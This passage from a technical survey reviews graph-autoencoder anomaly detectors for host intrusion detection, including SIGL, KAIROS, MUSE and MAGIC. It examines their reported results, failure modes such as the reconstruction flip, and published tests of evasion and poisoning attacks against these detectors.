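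The encoder is a graph LSTM, a network that works through the nodes in time order and computes each process's embedding from the features of that process and the nodes that came before it. The decoder reconstructs only the features of processes, so files and network connections affect the result as context but have no reconstruction error of their own.

SIGL combines the processes' reconstruction errors into one score for the installation. It sorts the errors into groups of similar size and averages the group with the largest errors. The alarm threshold is the mean of this score over a set of benign validation graphs, plus three standard deviations. SIGL uses the group with the largest errors because a few benign processes, such as those with many descendants, had errors orders of magnitude above the rest. A threshold based on the average process would have constantly raised alarms about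 them.

The team trained a separate model for each of 20 programs, mostly on 75 to 90 benign installations each, using logs from 141 Windows machines at NEC Laboratories America. It tested the models on 625 malicious installers. Six came from real attacks, and the team made the others by combining ordinary installers with real malware.

*SIGL* reached 94% precision and 99% recall. Two older provenance-based detectors, StreamSpot and Frappuccino, had similar precision but found only 52% and 12% of the malicious installers. SIGL raised false alarms on 42 of the 488 benign test installations, or about one in twelve. More than half of the test installations were malicious, so precision would be much lower in an office where nearly every installer is clean.

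Firefox and OneDrive gave the worst results. Their installations sometimes included a software update, and the training data contained too few updates for the models to reconstruct them well. For Firefox, the reported precision and recall imply four false alarms and six missed installers out of 20. This is hard to reconcile with the team's statement that benign and malicious scores did not overlap for any program. A single threshold can produce both false alarms and misses only if some benign installation scores higher than some malicious one.

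The process scores also help an analyst find the cause of an alarm. For three-quarters of the programs, SIGL placed the malware among the five highest-scoring processes, or one step from one of them, in more than half of the malicious installations. It did less well on Foobar, a music player, because SIGL adds a new version of a process when its state changes, and many versions of one process filled the top of the list.

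SIGL handled new releases fairly well. It was tested on 19 programs, each in a neighbouring version that the model had not seen, with one clean and one malicious installation per program. It caught all 19 malicious installations and raised false alarms on three of the clean ones. There is also some evidence that SIGL tolerates contaminated training data. With malware in up to 25% of the training graphs, AUROC stayed above 0.90 for most programs.

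### KAIROS: scoring events over time

SIGL's approach depends on a graph with a clear end. A whole computer produces events without stopping, and an intruder may wait days between steps. Cheng, Lv and colleagues (2024), in *KAIROS*, built a detector for this setting. It works in four steps:

1. **Predict each event.** When an event arrives, the encoder combines the recent neighbourhoods of the two nodes with a state vector that summarizes each node's history. From this, the decoder predicts which of nine types the event is, such as read, write or send. The error is −ln p, where p is the probability given to the actual type.
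2. **Find suspicious nodes.** In every 15-minute window, KAIROS picks out events with errors more than 1.5 standard deviations above that window's mean. A node in such an event counts as suspicious only if it is also rare, measured by ln(N / (N_v + 1)), where N is the number of windows and N_v the number that contain the node.
3. **Connect the windows.** KAIROS places windows that share a suspicious node in the same queue, even if hours of ordinary activity lie between them.
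4. **Score the queue.** A window's score is the mean of its errors above the cut-off from step 2, and the queue's score is the product of its window scores. KAIROS raises an alarm if the product exceeds a threshold set on benign validation data.

Almost any window has some events above its own cut-off, so much of the filtering depends on the rareness test. With 400 windows, a node that has never appeared before gets a rareness of 5.99, while one that appeared in 99 windows gets 1.39.

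Multiplying the window scores favours anomalies that persist. Three connected windows that score 3 each give 27, more than a single window that scores 10. This helps detect slow attacks, but a harmless new program that keeps running can also build up a high score.

KAIROS differs from the earlier edge-error example in that its decoder predicts the type of an event that has already happened, not whether the event should have happened. If a compromised browser sends data to an attacker's server, the decoder can easily predict "send", because browsers routinely send data to outside addresses.

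Something similar happened in one of the DARPA tests. The attacker broke in through Firefox, ran a series of malicious programs with administrator rights and, days later, took over a mail process to scan the network. KAIROS assigned low reconstruction errors to Firefox's communication with two malicious addresses and omitted that communication from its report. It still detected the attack because Firefox's later behaviour was unusual.

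Cheng and colleagues tested KAIROS on seven DARPA datasets, in which 0.003% to 0.16% of events were attack events. They also tested it on an easier laboratory dataset, where it made no errors. The table counts 15-minute windows in the DARPA data. E3 and E5 are two rounds of the Transparent Computing exercises, and OpTC is a related DARPA programme.

| Dataset | Attack windows found | False alarms | Precision | Precision after relabelling |
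|---|---|---|---|---|
| E3-THEIA | 9 of 9 | 2 | 0.82 | 0.91 |
| E3-CADETS | 4 of 4 | 1 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| E3-ClearScope | 5 of 5 | 2 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| E5-THEIA | 2 of 2 | 1 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| E5-CADETS | 7 of 7 | 9 | 0.44 | 1.00 |
| E5-ClearScope | 10 of 10 | 5 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| OpTC | 22 of 22 | 16 | 0.58 | 0.84 |

KAIROS found every attack window, though there were only 59 and many belonged to the same attack. The last column needs some caution because Cheng and colleagues inspected the false alarms and reclassified some as correct when they involved a process that the attacker had compromised earlier. In E5-CADETS, for example, the web server Nginx resumed serving normal requests after the break-in. Treating such a process as compromised is reasonable, but under the same rule, a window in which Nginx kept running without an alarm should count as a miss. The number of windows counted as correctly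 ignored did not change for any dataset, so the relabelling could only improve the results.

In E5-ClearScope, the false alarms came from screencap, a program absent from the training data. After Cheng and colleagues retrained the model on the false alarms from one day, the two false alarms on the other test day disappeared, and KAIROS still found all six of that day's attack windows.

KAIROS also reduces what an analyst has to read by grouping the high-error events into clusters and drawing each as a small graph. In E3-THEIA, this cut 3.4 million events in the flagged windows to 31 edges.

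The results for both systems come from the teams that built them. Independent re-evaluations appear below, with the discussion of thresholds.

### Edges, nodes or whole graphs

The choice of scoring level affects what an alarm can point to and how many alarms there will be.

| Level | What an alarm locates | Cost of scoring | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edge | One event or connection | One prediction per recorded edge | Too many separate alarms |
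| Node | One process, file or account | Its feature error, plus its edges or a full row of the adjacency matrix | Busy nodes can score high just for being busy |
| Graph | One installation or period of time | All the errors inside it, plus a rule for combining them | Small attacks disappear in the average |

Edge scores are the most precise, and they are practical to compute as long as the detector scores only recorded events. E3-THEIA has 690,105 nodes and 32.4 million events. KAIROS processed about 11,000 events per second, and its slowest 15-minute window in that dataset, with about 2.5 million events, took 229 seconds. Scoring only recorded events avoids reconstructing the full adjacency matrix, which would have 476 billion entries, but the detector then cannot detect that an expected event is missing.

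The number of alarms is a bigger problem. If only 0.1% of benign events in E3-THEIA scored above the threshold, the analyst would get about 32,000 false alarms. KAIROS needs its rareness test and its queues mainly for this reason.

Node scores give the analyst a shorter list, but the engineer has to decide how to combine each node's errors. A sum tends to give busy nodes higher scores. A web server with 200 edges and an error of 0.34 on each scores 68, while a quiet process with a single error of 4.6 scores 4.6. A mean reverses this order, but it can also hide one very strange event among a busy process's many ordinary ones.

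DOMINANT's structure error covers a full row of the adjacency matrix for each node, so the computation for the whole graph grows with the square of the number of nodes. Liu's code can reduce this computation by processing a large graph in batches, but then it compares a node only with the other nodes sampled for its batch.

Averaging reconstruction error over a whole graph loses the most information about an attack. In the E3-THEIA dataset, 3,119 of the 32.4 million events belonged to the attack. Even if each of them had ten times the error of a benign event, the dataset's average error would rise by less than 0.1%. Ordinary day-to-day differences would almost certainly be larger.

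Shorter windows reduce this dilution. Cheng and colleagues got similar results with windows of 10 to 30 minutes and missed more attacks with 60-minute windows. Five-minute windows were slightly worse, probably because they contain too little context.

SIGL and KAIROS score using only the largest errors rather than a plain average, so thousands of well-reconstructed events can't lower the score. This also makes them more sensitive to unusual but harmless activity, such as the OneDrive updates and screencap.

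The level also affects how good a detector looks in a published table. These are the precision and recall of KAIROS on the two datasets for which Cheng and colleagues report all three levels, before any relabelling of windows:

| Dataset | Whole graph | 15-minute window | Node |
|---|---|---|---|
| E3-THEIA | 1.00 / 1.00 | 0.82 / 1.00 | 1.00 / 0.95 |
| E3-CADETS | 1.00 / 1.00 | 0.80 / 1.00 | 1.00 / 0.95 |

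If a detector flags one window, graph-level scoring counts the whole graph as detected and ignores false alarms elsewhere in an attack graph. Cheng and colleagues warn that this kind of evaluation can mislead. The node-level scoring is also lenient. It follows the method of an earlier detector, ThreaTrace, which labels nodes up to two steps from an attack as part of it and does not count false alarms close to those nodes. Engineers comparing two detectors should therefore first check that both sets of figures count the same thing.

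Using only the largest errors still works only if the attack produces large errors. Firefox's traffic to the malicious addresses did not produce them, and in the reconstruction flip, an entire unfamiliar graph can have a lower error than the training graphs.

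## Why some anomalies are reconstructed well

Anomaly detection by reconstruction error relies on unfamiliar activity being hard to reconstruct, but this can fail even for a tiny autoencoder. Suppose the training inputs are pairs (x, y) on the line y = x, with values from 0 to 10, and the network must compress each pair into one number. A linear network can reconstruct these pairs exactly by storing the average z = (x + y)/2 and decoding it as (z, z). It then also reconstructs (100, 100) exactly, although that point is far outside the training range.

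| Input | Rebuilt as | Squared error |
|---|---|---|
| (5, 5), a typical benign point | (5, 5) | 0 |
| (4, 5), a benign point with some noise | (4.5, 4.5) | 0.5 |
| (1, −1) | (0, 0) | 2 |
| (1000, 1000) | (1000, 1000) | 0 |

The detector catches (1, −1) but misses (1000, 1000), which is 1,400 units from the nearest training point, because the error measures only a point's distance from the line, not its position along it. If x and y were the numbers of files a program reads and writes, ransomware that read and rewrote a thousand files would have a lower error than an ordinary program that read four and wrote five.

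Bouman and Heskes (2025), in *Autoencoders for Anomaly Detection Are Unreliable*, prove that every fully trained linear autoencoder perfectly reconstructs some points far from its training data. An autoencoder of this kind that compresses its input to d numbers reconstructs each point by projecting it onto a flat d-dimensional surface. Every point on that surface has zero error, and the surface extends forever, so it includes points arbitrarily far from the training data. Bouman and Heskes call this out-of-bounds reconstruction. The mathematics goes back to work on linear networks in the late 1980s.

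### Non-linear networks

Practical autoencoders are nonlinear, but many use ReLU units, which are linear when active. For data on a diagonal line, Bouman and Heskes show that a simple ReLU network can have the same flaw as the linear one, because its unit is active for every training point and stays active for larger values.

The explanation offered for more complicated data is unproven. Far enough outside the training data, moving further in the same direction no longer switches any unit on or off, so the network behaves like a linear one. If the encoder and decoder don't match perfectly there, the reconstruction error eventually grows with distance, but it can stay low over a long distance.

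Experiments on small two-dimensional datasets mapped the reconstruction error across the plane. With one cluster of training points and ReLU units, an area well outside the cluster had a lower error than much of the cluster. With two clusters, the error was also low in part of the gap between them. Sigmoid units level off at large inputs, which mostly prevented low errors far from the data. They still produced low errors between two clusters, although no point there had a lower error than all the benign points.

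The next test used MNIST, a collection of handwritten digit images. Bouman and Heskes trained a network on a few digits, then searched for images that it rebuilt well but that looked like none of those digits. After training on 4, 5 and 7, they found an image with an error of 0.014, while the lowest error on any training image was 8.47. After training on 0 and 1, they found a blend of the two digits with an error of 0.022, while the lowest training error was 1.61. (These figures are probably totals over all pixels, because the mean squared error can't exceed 1 when pixel values lie between 0 and 1.) A detector that flags errors above a threshold would have to flag every training image to catch either of these images.

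Simple copying doesn't explain these results, because the embedding had only two numbers per image. Some of the low errors were harmless. For example, one low-error region next to the 1s contained slanted 1s, which a detector should accept.

Bouman and Heskes were searching for failures, so their results don't measure how often a real anomaly would fall in a low-error region. The failures also depended on the choice of digits and on the random seed, and some low-error regions vanished in one epoch and came back in the next. An engineer who has only benign data can't detect these failures from the validation error. Bouman and Heskes therefore recommend searching a trained network for such regions before relying on it.

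None of these experiments used graphs, but the argument about ReLU should also apply to a graph autoencoder that reconstructs numerical node features, such as the duration of a connection. AutoGraphAD's scaling of connection features wouldn't help with the ransomware example, because (5, 5) and (1000, 1000) would both become (0.71, 0.71).

Edge decoders usually end in a sigmoid, which bounds their outputs, but they have a related problem. In Kipf and Welling's encoder, doubling every node feature doubles every embedding, which quadruples every inner product. The table shows the effect on two edges from the earlier browser example.

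| Edge | Inner product | Error | Inner product after doubling | Error after doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Browser to settings file | 0.9 | 0.34 | 3.6 | 0.03 |
| Browser to password file | −2.5 | 2.58 | −10 | 10.0 |

Larger feature values make the decoder's predictions more confident, which lowers the error where they were right and raises it where they were wrong. So a graph with feature values far outside the training range could have a lower error than the training graphs if its edges follow the usual pattern. This can't happen when the only feature is a node's type, because the type is encoded using only 0s and 1s.

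### The reconstruction flip

An unfamiliar graph can score well without having unusual features. Kim and colleagues demonstrated the reconstruction flip with artificial graphs of ten nodes, split into two communities of five. In the 500 training graphs, two nodes had an edge with probability 0.7 if they belonged to the same community and 0.3 if they didn't. In the 500 unseen graphs, the probabilities were 0.9 and 0.1. The trained autoencoder reconstructed the unseen graphs better than the training graphs, whether it used cross-entropy or squared error.

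A simplified model helps to explain why. Suppose training has taught the decoder only the average pattern, so it predicts 0.7 for every pair inside a community and 0.3 for every pair across communities. Its expected errors per pair are then:

| Graphs | Edge probability inside / between | Cross-entropy | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training graphs | 0.7 / 0.3 | 0.61 | 0.21 |
| Stronger communities | 0.9 / 0.1 | 0.44 | 0.13 |
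| No communities | 0.5 / 0.5 | 0.78 | 0.29 |

Each exception to the community pattern adds a lot to the reconstruction error, and the training graphs contain many exceptions. The unseen graphs have stronger communities and fewer exceptions, so their error is lower even though the model never trained on anything like them. The number of edges explains little of the difference, since the training graphs average 21.5 edges and the unseen graphs 20.5. A real graph autoencoder also receives the graph it has to rebuild, so its errors will differ from these.

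Kim and colleagues found the same effect with cycles. They trained an autoencoder on rings of nine nodes, each with a tenth node attached to the side, and it reconstructed a plain ring of ten nodes better than the training graphs. The effect also occurred when the autoencoder reconstructed node features instead of edges.

In experiments by Kim and colleagues, the usual assumption failed when the unseen graphs had a purer form of the training pattern, but it held when they had a different pattern. When the model was trained on communities and tested on the rings with a side node, the training graphs had the lower error after enough epochs. The same was true when the two sets were swapped.

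In security, the worrying case would be malicious activity that is more regular than ordinary work. People open the wrong file, go back and get interrupted, while a script that collects documents may repeat one common sequence thousands of times without exception. Kim and colleagues didn't test provenance graphs, so this is only a plausible example. Their artificial graphs were also unusually easy to learn from, because each node had its own identifier as its feature and the same five nodes formed a community in every graph. Processes on a real computer don't have such fixed roles.

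### What the theorems prove

Kim and colleagues also proved two theorems about the community graphs, using a much simpler model. It has one layer and no ReLU or sigmoid, and its output is

Â = (AW)(AW)ᵀ

where A is the adjacency matrix and W is a matrix of weights that starts as the identity. Training consists of one step of gradient descent on the expected squared error. In words, the theorems are:

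1. **The improvement carries over.** A training step on graphs with communities of one strength also lowers the expected error on graphs with communities of any other strength. This holds for graphs of at least 12 nodes.
2. **Stronger patterns improve more.** The same step lowers the expected error more on graphs with stronger communities than on the training graphs themselves. This holds for graphs of at least 34 nodes, if the difference in strength isn't tiny.

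Both theorems require a sufficiently small step. They also concern averages over random graphs, so an individual graph can behave differently. Neither covers the graphs in the experiments, which had only ten nodes.

A more serious limit is that the second theorem compares how much the errors fall, not how large they are afterwards. Before the training step, W is the identity, so Â equals A², and each entry for a pair of nodes is the number of neighbours they share. These numbers are far too large as predictions of values that are 0 or 1. For graphs of 34 nodes, the expected squared error per entry is about 65 with edge probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3, and about 76 with 0.9 and 0.1. Predicting zero everywhere would give an error of about 0.5.

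The graphs with stronger communities therefore start with a larger error, and the first step mainly shrinks outputs that are much too big. Their error falls more, but from a higher starting point, so it doesn't necessarily end up lower. The theorems are consistent with the reconstruction flip, but the evidence that it happens in trained networks comes from the experiments.

### Reversed scores on real graphs

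Kim and colleagues looked for the flip in ten real, public datasets of molecules, proteins and social networks, each with two classes of graphs, such as enzymes and other proteins. They treated one class as normal and the other as anomalous, then swapped the two. The next table gives the AUROC in each direction for two detectors on four of the datasets. GAE is a version of Kipf and Welling's autoencoder that uses reconstruction error as its anomaly score. GLADC, an earlier detector, combines a graph autoencoder with contrastive learning, which trains a network by comparing graphs with one another.

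| Dataset | GAE | GAE, classes swapped | GLADC | GLADC, classes swapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protein | 0.767 | 0.458 | 0.605 | 0.409 |
| AIDS | 0.999 | 0.722 | 0.980 | 0.047 |
| DD | 0.678 | 0.616 | 0.747 | 0.295 |
| Reddit | 0.863 | 0.632 | 0.833 | 0.211 |

Kim and colleagues cite GAE's 0.458 on the protein data as evidence that the flip occurs outside artificial graphs. They note that in both classes of protein, linked nodes tend to have the same attribute, and that this tendency is stronger in the anomalies, which fits their explanation. But the result is weak evidence on its own, because the standard deviation over five runs was 0.091, which makes 0.458 hard to distinguish from chance.

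On the AIDS dataset of molecules, GLADC's AUROC fell from 0.980 to 0.047 when the normal and anomalous classes were swapped. After the swap, nearly every anomaly scored lower than nearly every normal graph.

The two GLADC figures for each dataset also add up to roughly 1, as would happen if the detector ranked graphs in the same order whichever class it had trained on. Its score may mostly measure some property of the graphs, such as size or complexity, rather than how unfamiliar they are. An evaluation in only one direction could have made GLADC look almost perfect on the AIDS data. The cause may not be the reconstruction flip in the strict sense, because GLADC's score doesn't come from reconstruction alone.

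### MUSE: using more than the mean error

A whole-graph detector usually reduces thousands of errors to their mean, which loses information even without a flip. Kim and colleagues give an example of two graphs with very different numbers of edges but almost identical mean errors, 0.6622 and 0.6627. The individual errors were distributed quite differently. A smaller example shows how this can happen:

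| Errors in the graph | Mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 0.66, 0.66, 0.66, 0.66 | 0.66 | 0 |
| 0.10, 0.10, 0.10, 2.34 | 0.66 | 0.97 |

Averaging the node embeddings loses information in a similar way, as a later section explains.

MUSE, the detector that Kim and colleagues propose, keeps the standard deviation as well as the mean:

1. It trains a graph autoencoder on benign graphs to rebuild both edges and node features, while randomly dropping some edges from the input.
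2. For each graph, it computes the error of every node's features and of every pair of nodes.
3. It describes the graph by four numbers: the mean and standard deviation of the feature errors, and the mean and standard deviation of the edge errors.
4. It trains a second, ordinary autoencoder on these four numbers for the benign graphs. The anomaly score is how badly this second network rebuilds the four numbers of a new graph.

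The last step lets MUSE flag a graph whose errors are unusually low. In the simplified community model above, a benign graph of ten nodes has a mean cross-entropy of 0.61 with a standard deviation of about 0.06. A graph with stronger communities averages 0.44, almost three standard deviations below the benign mean. A detector that flags only high errors would miss this graph, but one that flags unusual errors in either direction would probably catch it.

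This step uses another autoencoder, and Bouman and Heskes's criticism applies to it too. Its hidden layers have 32 to 128 units for an input of only four numbers, so its size does not prevent it from copying the input. It seems to work well enough in practice, perhaps because four summary numbers can vary in fewer unexpected ways than a whole graph.

Kim and colleagues compared MUSE with 13 other methods on the ten datasets, averaging the two directions. MUSE had the best average rank and beat every other dedicated graph-level anomaly detector on eight datasets. Its AUROC ranged from 0.997 on AIDS to 0.638 on DHFR, another set of molecules, so it is not reliable on every dataset. But it removed the worst reversals. On the protein data, it scored 0.787 in one direction and 0.780 in the other. The anomalies in these tests were ordinary members of another class, not attacks. Kim and colleagues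 also used some labelled anomalies to tune every method.

They also tested MUSE with parts removed. The averages below cover all ten datasets and both directions.

| Method | Average AUROC |
|---|---|
| GAE, reconstruction error as the score | 0.661 |
| MUSE, feature errors only | 0.652 |
| MUSE, edge errors only | 0.720 |
| MUSE, standard deviations only | 0.698 |
| MUSE, means only | 0.716 |
| MUSE, complete | 0.746 |

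Adding the standard deviation to the means raised the average score by 0.030. The difference between GAE and the means-only version of MUSE was larger, at 0.055. The means-only version still passes the mean errors through the second autoencoder, so it can flag errors that are too low. It scored 0.710 on the protein data in the direction where GAE scored 0.458.

Much of MUSE's advantage may therefore come from treating low errors as suspicious rather than from the standard deviation. The comparison doesn't establish this, because MUSE also differs from GAE in other ways, including its feature errors and the dropped edges. Still, an engineer with an existing detector could start by checking for unusually low scores with very little work. This would cause more false alarms on quiet days, when a computer runs only its scheduled jobs and the graph is simpler than usual.

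MUSE doesn't solve the problem of small attacks in large graphs. In the earlier E3-THEIA example, where each attack event has ten times the benign error, the attack would raise the standard deviation of the graph's errors by only about 0.4%, assuming that the benign errors have a standard deviation equal to their mean. MUSE also reconstructs every pair of nodes, which is practical for the test datasets, whose graphs average 16 to 430 nodes, but not for a provenance graph with hundreds of thousands. A version that samples pairs did slightly worse on two larger benchmarks, with AUROCs of 0.660 instead of 0.681 and 0.722 instead of 0.728. MUSE might suit graphs that cover short time windows or single software installations.

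Kim and colleagues tested contamination by adding anomalous graphs equal to 10%, 20% and 30% of the training set. MUSE lost less accuracy than the two strongest competing detectors. This is encouraging, but the test compared only three methods, and the added graphs were not designed to do damage.

Results on other kinds of data are mixed. *Robust Anomaly Detection in Images using Adversarial Autoencoders* (2019) reports that autoencoder detectors for images are very sensitive to even slight contamination. But *Can't Boil This Frog* (2020) found that an autoencoder trained on sensor data from a water-treatment system withstood deliberate poisoning for all ten attacks the paper considered.

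### Inputs altered to change the score

The failures described so far can happen without an adversary, but an adversary can also alter an input specifically to change its reconstruction error. Training makes the error small on benign examples but doesn't directly limit how fast it changes near them. If an input has a thousand numbers, an adversary can change each one slightly, and the effects on the error can add up.

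*Robustness of Autoencoders for Anomaly Detection Under Adversarial Impact* (Goodge, Hooi and colleagues, 2020) studies autoencoders on data from an industrial testbed, where the anomalies were controlled physical attacks and the adversary tried to make them look normal. The paper proposes a defence called APAE, which adjusts an input's embedding to improve its reconstruction before computing the anomaly score.

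That defence did poorly in a later, harsher test. In *Adversarially Robust One-class Novelty Detection*, Lo, Oza and Patel (2021) used full access to the detector to make small changes to images and video frames. The changes were meant to lower the reconstruction error of anomalies and raise that of normal images. The table gives the AUROC of a plain autoencoder under one standard attack. The last column is for their own defence, PrincipaLS, which restricts the embedding to patterns learned from normal data and also trains on altered images.

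| Dataset | Unaltered | Altered, no defence | Altered, APAE | Altered, PrincipaLS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (digits) | 0.964 | 0.051 | 0.104 | 0.706 |
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | 0.892 | 0.088 | 0.174 | 0.613 |
| CIFAR-10 (photographs) | 0.550 | 0.034 | 0.097 | 0.246 |
| MVTec-AD (product defects) | 0.667 | 0.032 | 0.058 | 0.243 |
| ShanghaiTech (video) | 0.523 | 0.034 | 0.048 | 0.223 |

Without a defence, the ranking almost completely reversed on every dataset. PrincipaLS helped a lot on the two simplest datasets but left the AUROC well below chance on the other three, where the autoencoder was not a good detector to begin with. The six other detectors that Lo and colleagues tried were also vulnerable. All scored at least 0.946 on unaltered MNIST images, but none scored above 0.295 under attack.

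These numbers probably overstate what an intruder could achieve, because an intruder who wants to hide doesn't need to make normal activity look anomalous. Access to the detector also matters. When Lo and colleagues prepared the altered images on a different model, the undefended autoencoder still reached 0.790 on MNIST and 0.595 on MVTec-AD. But it fell to 0.227 on CIFAR-10, so keeping a model secret is not a dependable defence.

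It is uncertain how far any of this applies to graphs. Every pixel can change by a tiny amount, but an edge either exists or doesn't, and an intruder usually can't delete events already logged. Numerical features such as connection durations are more like pixels. However, the image tests limited how much each pixel could change, while an intruder may be able to add many harmless events, and a limit on pixel changes doesn't represent this.

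## Scoring by distance from benign embeddings

A detector can also score the embeddings themselves. After training, the engineer discards the decoder, runs the benign data through the encoder again and stores the resulting embeddings. New activity goes through the same encoder, and its anomaly score is the distance from its embedding to the stored ones.

This score can flag an anomaly even when the autoencoder reconstructs it well. But it works only if the encoder places unfamiliar activity far from benign activity, and the training loss doesn't require that.

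### Three distance formulas

Let z be the embedding of a new node or graph, and let z₁ to z_N be the stored benign embeddings. Three common scores are:

Nearest neighbour: min ‖z − zᵢ‖, over all stored embeddings

Average over k neighbours: d(z) / d̄, where d(z) = (1/k) · Σ ‖z − zᵢ‖, summed over the k nearest stored embeddings

Cluster centre: min ‖z − cⱼ‖, where cⱼ is the mean of benign cluster j

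In the second formula, d̄ is the average of d over the benign embeddings. A score of 2 means the new embedding is twice as far from its neighbours as a benign one is on average.

This example uses eight benign embeddings in two dimensions. Four come from browsers, at (0, 0), (2, 0), (0, 2) and (2, 2), and four from backup programs, at (8, 0), (10, 0), (8, 2) and (10, 2). With k = 2, the two nearest neighbours of every benign embedding are at distance 2, so d̄ = 2. The table gives scores for three new processes. The last column uses a single centre, (5, 1), for all the benign data.

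| New embedding | Nearest neighbour | Two neighbours, normalised | Nearer of two centres | Single centre |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 1) | 1.00 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 3.00 |
| (5, 1) | 3.16 | 1.58 | 4.00 | 0.00 |
| (1, 6) | 4.12 | 2.06 | 5.00 | 6.40 |

The process at (5, 1) resembles neither a browser nor a backup program, yet it scores zero when the detector uses a single centre. Scoring against cluster centres takes little computation, because the detector compares each embedding with only a handful of points, but it works only if the clusters match the real groups in the benign data.

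The nearest-neighbour distance is sensitive to malicious nodes in the training data. If one malicious process at (1, 6) were in that data, a later process with the same embedding would score 0. The average over two neighbours would still be 2.06 before normalisation, half of what it was without the contamination. A larger k gives more protection, unless an attack leaves enough similar nodes in the training data to make up all k neighbours, and a port scan can leave thousands.

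Dividing by a single average d̄ also treats all benign behaviour as equally regular. Programs whose behaviour varies a lot will score higher than programs that do the same thing every day. An older method, the local outlier factor, corrects for this by comparing a point's neighbour distances with those of its neighbours.

### How MAGIC works

MAGIC, the provenance-based detector mentioned in earlier sections, uses the normalised average with k = 10. It works in six steps:

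1. **Build the graph.** Every type of entity and event gets its own trainable vector. MAGIC merges repeated events between the same two entities into one edge, which removed 79.6% of the edges in the E3-Trace dataset. It has no learned vector for a type that never occurred in training.
2. **Mask.** During training, MAGIC replaces the features of half the nodes with a shared placeholder vector. All edges stay visible.
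3. **Encode.** Three graph attention layers pass messages along the edges. Attention means that the network learns how much weight each neighbour's message gets. The node embedding joins the node's starting vector and the outputs of all three layers end to end, so it covers the node itself and its surroundings up to three hops away.
4. **Decode, in training only.** One decoder rebuilds the hidden features. Its error for a node is (1 − cos)³, where cos is the cosine similarity between the real and rebuilt features. A node rebuilt with a similarity of 0.9 adds 0.001, and one with 0.5 adds 0.125, so training concentrates on the difficult nodes. A second decoder, a small neural network, predicts whether an edge joins two sampled nodes.
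5. **Store.** MAGIC puts the benign embeddings in a k-d tree, a data structure for finding nearby points, and computes d̄.
6. **Score.** It finds the ten nearest benign embeddings of each new one, computes the normalised distance and raises an alarm above a threshold, which Jia and colleagues chose separately for each dataset.

The edge decoder in step 4 replaces Kipf and Welling's inner product, which favours edges between similar nodes, because a process and the file it reads need not be similar.

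For single entities, MAGIC stores and scores node embeddings. For a whole batch of logs, it averages the node embeddings into one graph embedding and compares it with those of benign batches. Scoring entities only in batches already flagged as anomalous saves computation and removes some false alarms. However, if the batch score misses an attack, MAGIC never examines the entities involved, and the next section explains how averaging can hide an attack.

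In a worked case from E3-Trace, the malicious process tcexec and its connections scored between 3,599 and 6,803, while the benign entities scored at most 1,636. These ratios are far larger than the 2.06 in the example above, probably because MAGIC describes nodes only by type, so many benign entities have identical surroundings and embeddings. Their distance to their neighbours is then zero, which makes d̄ tiny.

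### Detection results

Jia and colleagues tested batch scoring on two simulated datasets and entity scoring on three DARPA datasets. They averaged the results over 100 random seeds, which is why the results include fractions.

| Dataset | Scored items | Benign | Malicious | Malicious found | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| StreamSpot | Batches | 100 | 100 | 100 | 0.59 |
| Unicorn Wget | Batches | 25 | 25 | 24 | 0.5 |
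| E3-Trace | Entities | 616,025 | 68,082 | 68,072 | 569 |
| E3-THEIA | Entities | 319,448 | 25,319 | 25,318 | 456 |
| E3-CADETS | Entities | 344,327 | 12,846 | 12,816 | 759 |

StreamSpot is easy because each batch records a single activity, such as watching YouTube or checking email. The Wget result is more impressive because that dataset's supply-chain attacks were designed to resemble normal work.

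One attack dominates E3-Trace, where the entity results look nearly perfect. Of the dataset's 68,082 malicious entities, 67,345 belong to an intrusion that scanned the local network, and most of those are probably connections from the scan. Another attack, a phishing executable, involved only five entities, and MAGIC found three. If that had been the only attack in the test data, an analyst would have received three correct alarms and 569 false ones. Jia and colleagues note that most of the entities MAGIC missed were files and libraries, which tend to behave like benign ones.

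The labels also make high recall easier. MAGIC's tests use the lenient ThreaTrace labels described earlier, which count even benign nodes within two hops of a malicious one as part of the attack. MAGIC's encoder mixes information across three hops, so a malicious node changes the embeddings of those benign nodes. Flagging them therefore doesn't show that MAGIC can tell a malicious node from its neighbours.

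### False alarms and retraining

Jia and colleagues estimate about 40 false alarms a day on E3-Trace. They seem to have divided the 569 false alarms by the two weeks of data collection, but all 569 come from the last 20% of the log. If events were spread evenly, this part covers less than three days, and the rate is closer to 200 a day.

They also measured how the false-positive rate depends on the amount of training data and whether analyst feedback can make up for a shortage. Every row below uses the last 20% of E3-Trace for testing.

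| Initial training data | Feedback added | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| First 80% | None | 0.089% |
| First 20% | None | 0.426% |
| First 20% | False alarms from the next 20% | 0.272% |
| First 20% | False alarms and correctly ignored entities from the next 20% | 0.220% |
| First 20% | The same, from the next 40% | 0.173% |

The test data contains 616,025 benign entities, so a false positive rate of 0.426% is about 2,600 false alarms. The most extensive feedback reduces this to about 1,070, which is still roughly twice the number after training on 80% of the log.

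When MAGIC is retrained, its encoder can learn from any new data, but its stored set takes in only embeddings that someone has confirmed as benign. When the set grows too large, MAGIC deletes the oldest embeddings, so a job that runs once a quarter could start causing false alarms again.

This experiment used only benign logs, so it can't show whether retraining made MAGIC miss more attacks. It also used better feedback than a real office could provide, because an analyst can check a few hundred alarms, but nobody will confirm that hundreds of thousands of entities that raised no alarm are harmless. If an engineer adds those entities unchecked, the next attack's embeddings may lie close to those of malicious entities that MAGIC missed.

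### MAGIC under attack

Although their threat model excludes evasion and poisoning, Jia and colleagues ran a small test of both on E3-Trace. They assumed an attacker with no access to the model and no feedback from it.

| Change to the data | AUROC |
|---|---|
| None | 0.9999 |
| Evasion: malicious entities get features like those of benign ones | 0.9999 |
| Evasion: extra edges join malicious and benign entities | 0.9999 |
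| Evasion: both changes | 0.9994 |
| Poisoning: benign entities get features like those of malicious ones | 0.9942 |

The poisoning test altered 161,029 entities, or 5% of the benign entities in the dataset. Jia and colleagues describe the damage as a loss of 0.057, but their table gives 0.0057. They conclude that MAGIC is robust and that few attackers could alter so many entities without leaving traces.

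AUROC is a poor measure for this purpose because it averages over all 68,082 malicious entities, nearly all of them from one noisy attack. If the five entities of the phishing attack fell from the top of the ranking to the bottom, AUROC would drop by only 0.00007. A more useful result would have been the share of each attack's entities that still scored above the alarm threshold.

The test also did not cover batch scoring or the other two DARPA datasets. It included no adaptive adversary searching for the changes that would lower the scores most, so the results apply only to an attacker who makes one blind attempt.

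### Distance or reconstruction error?

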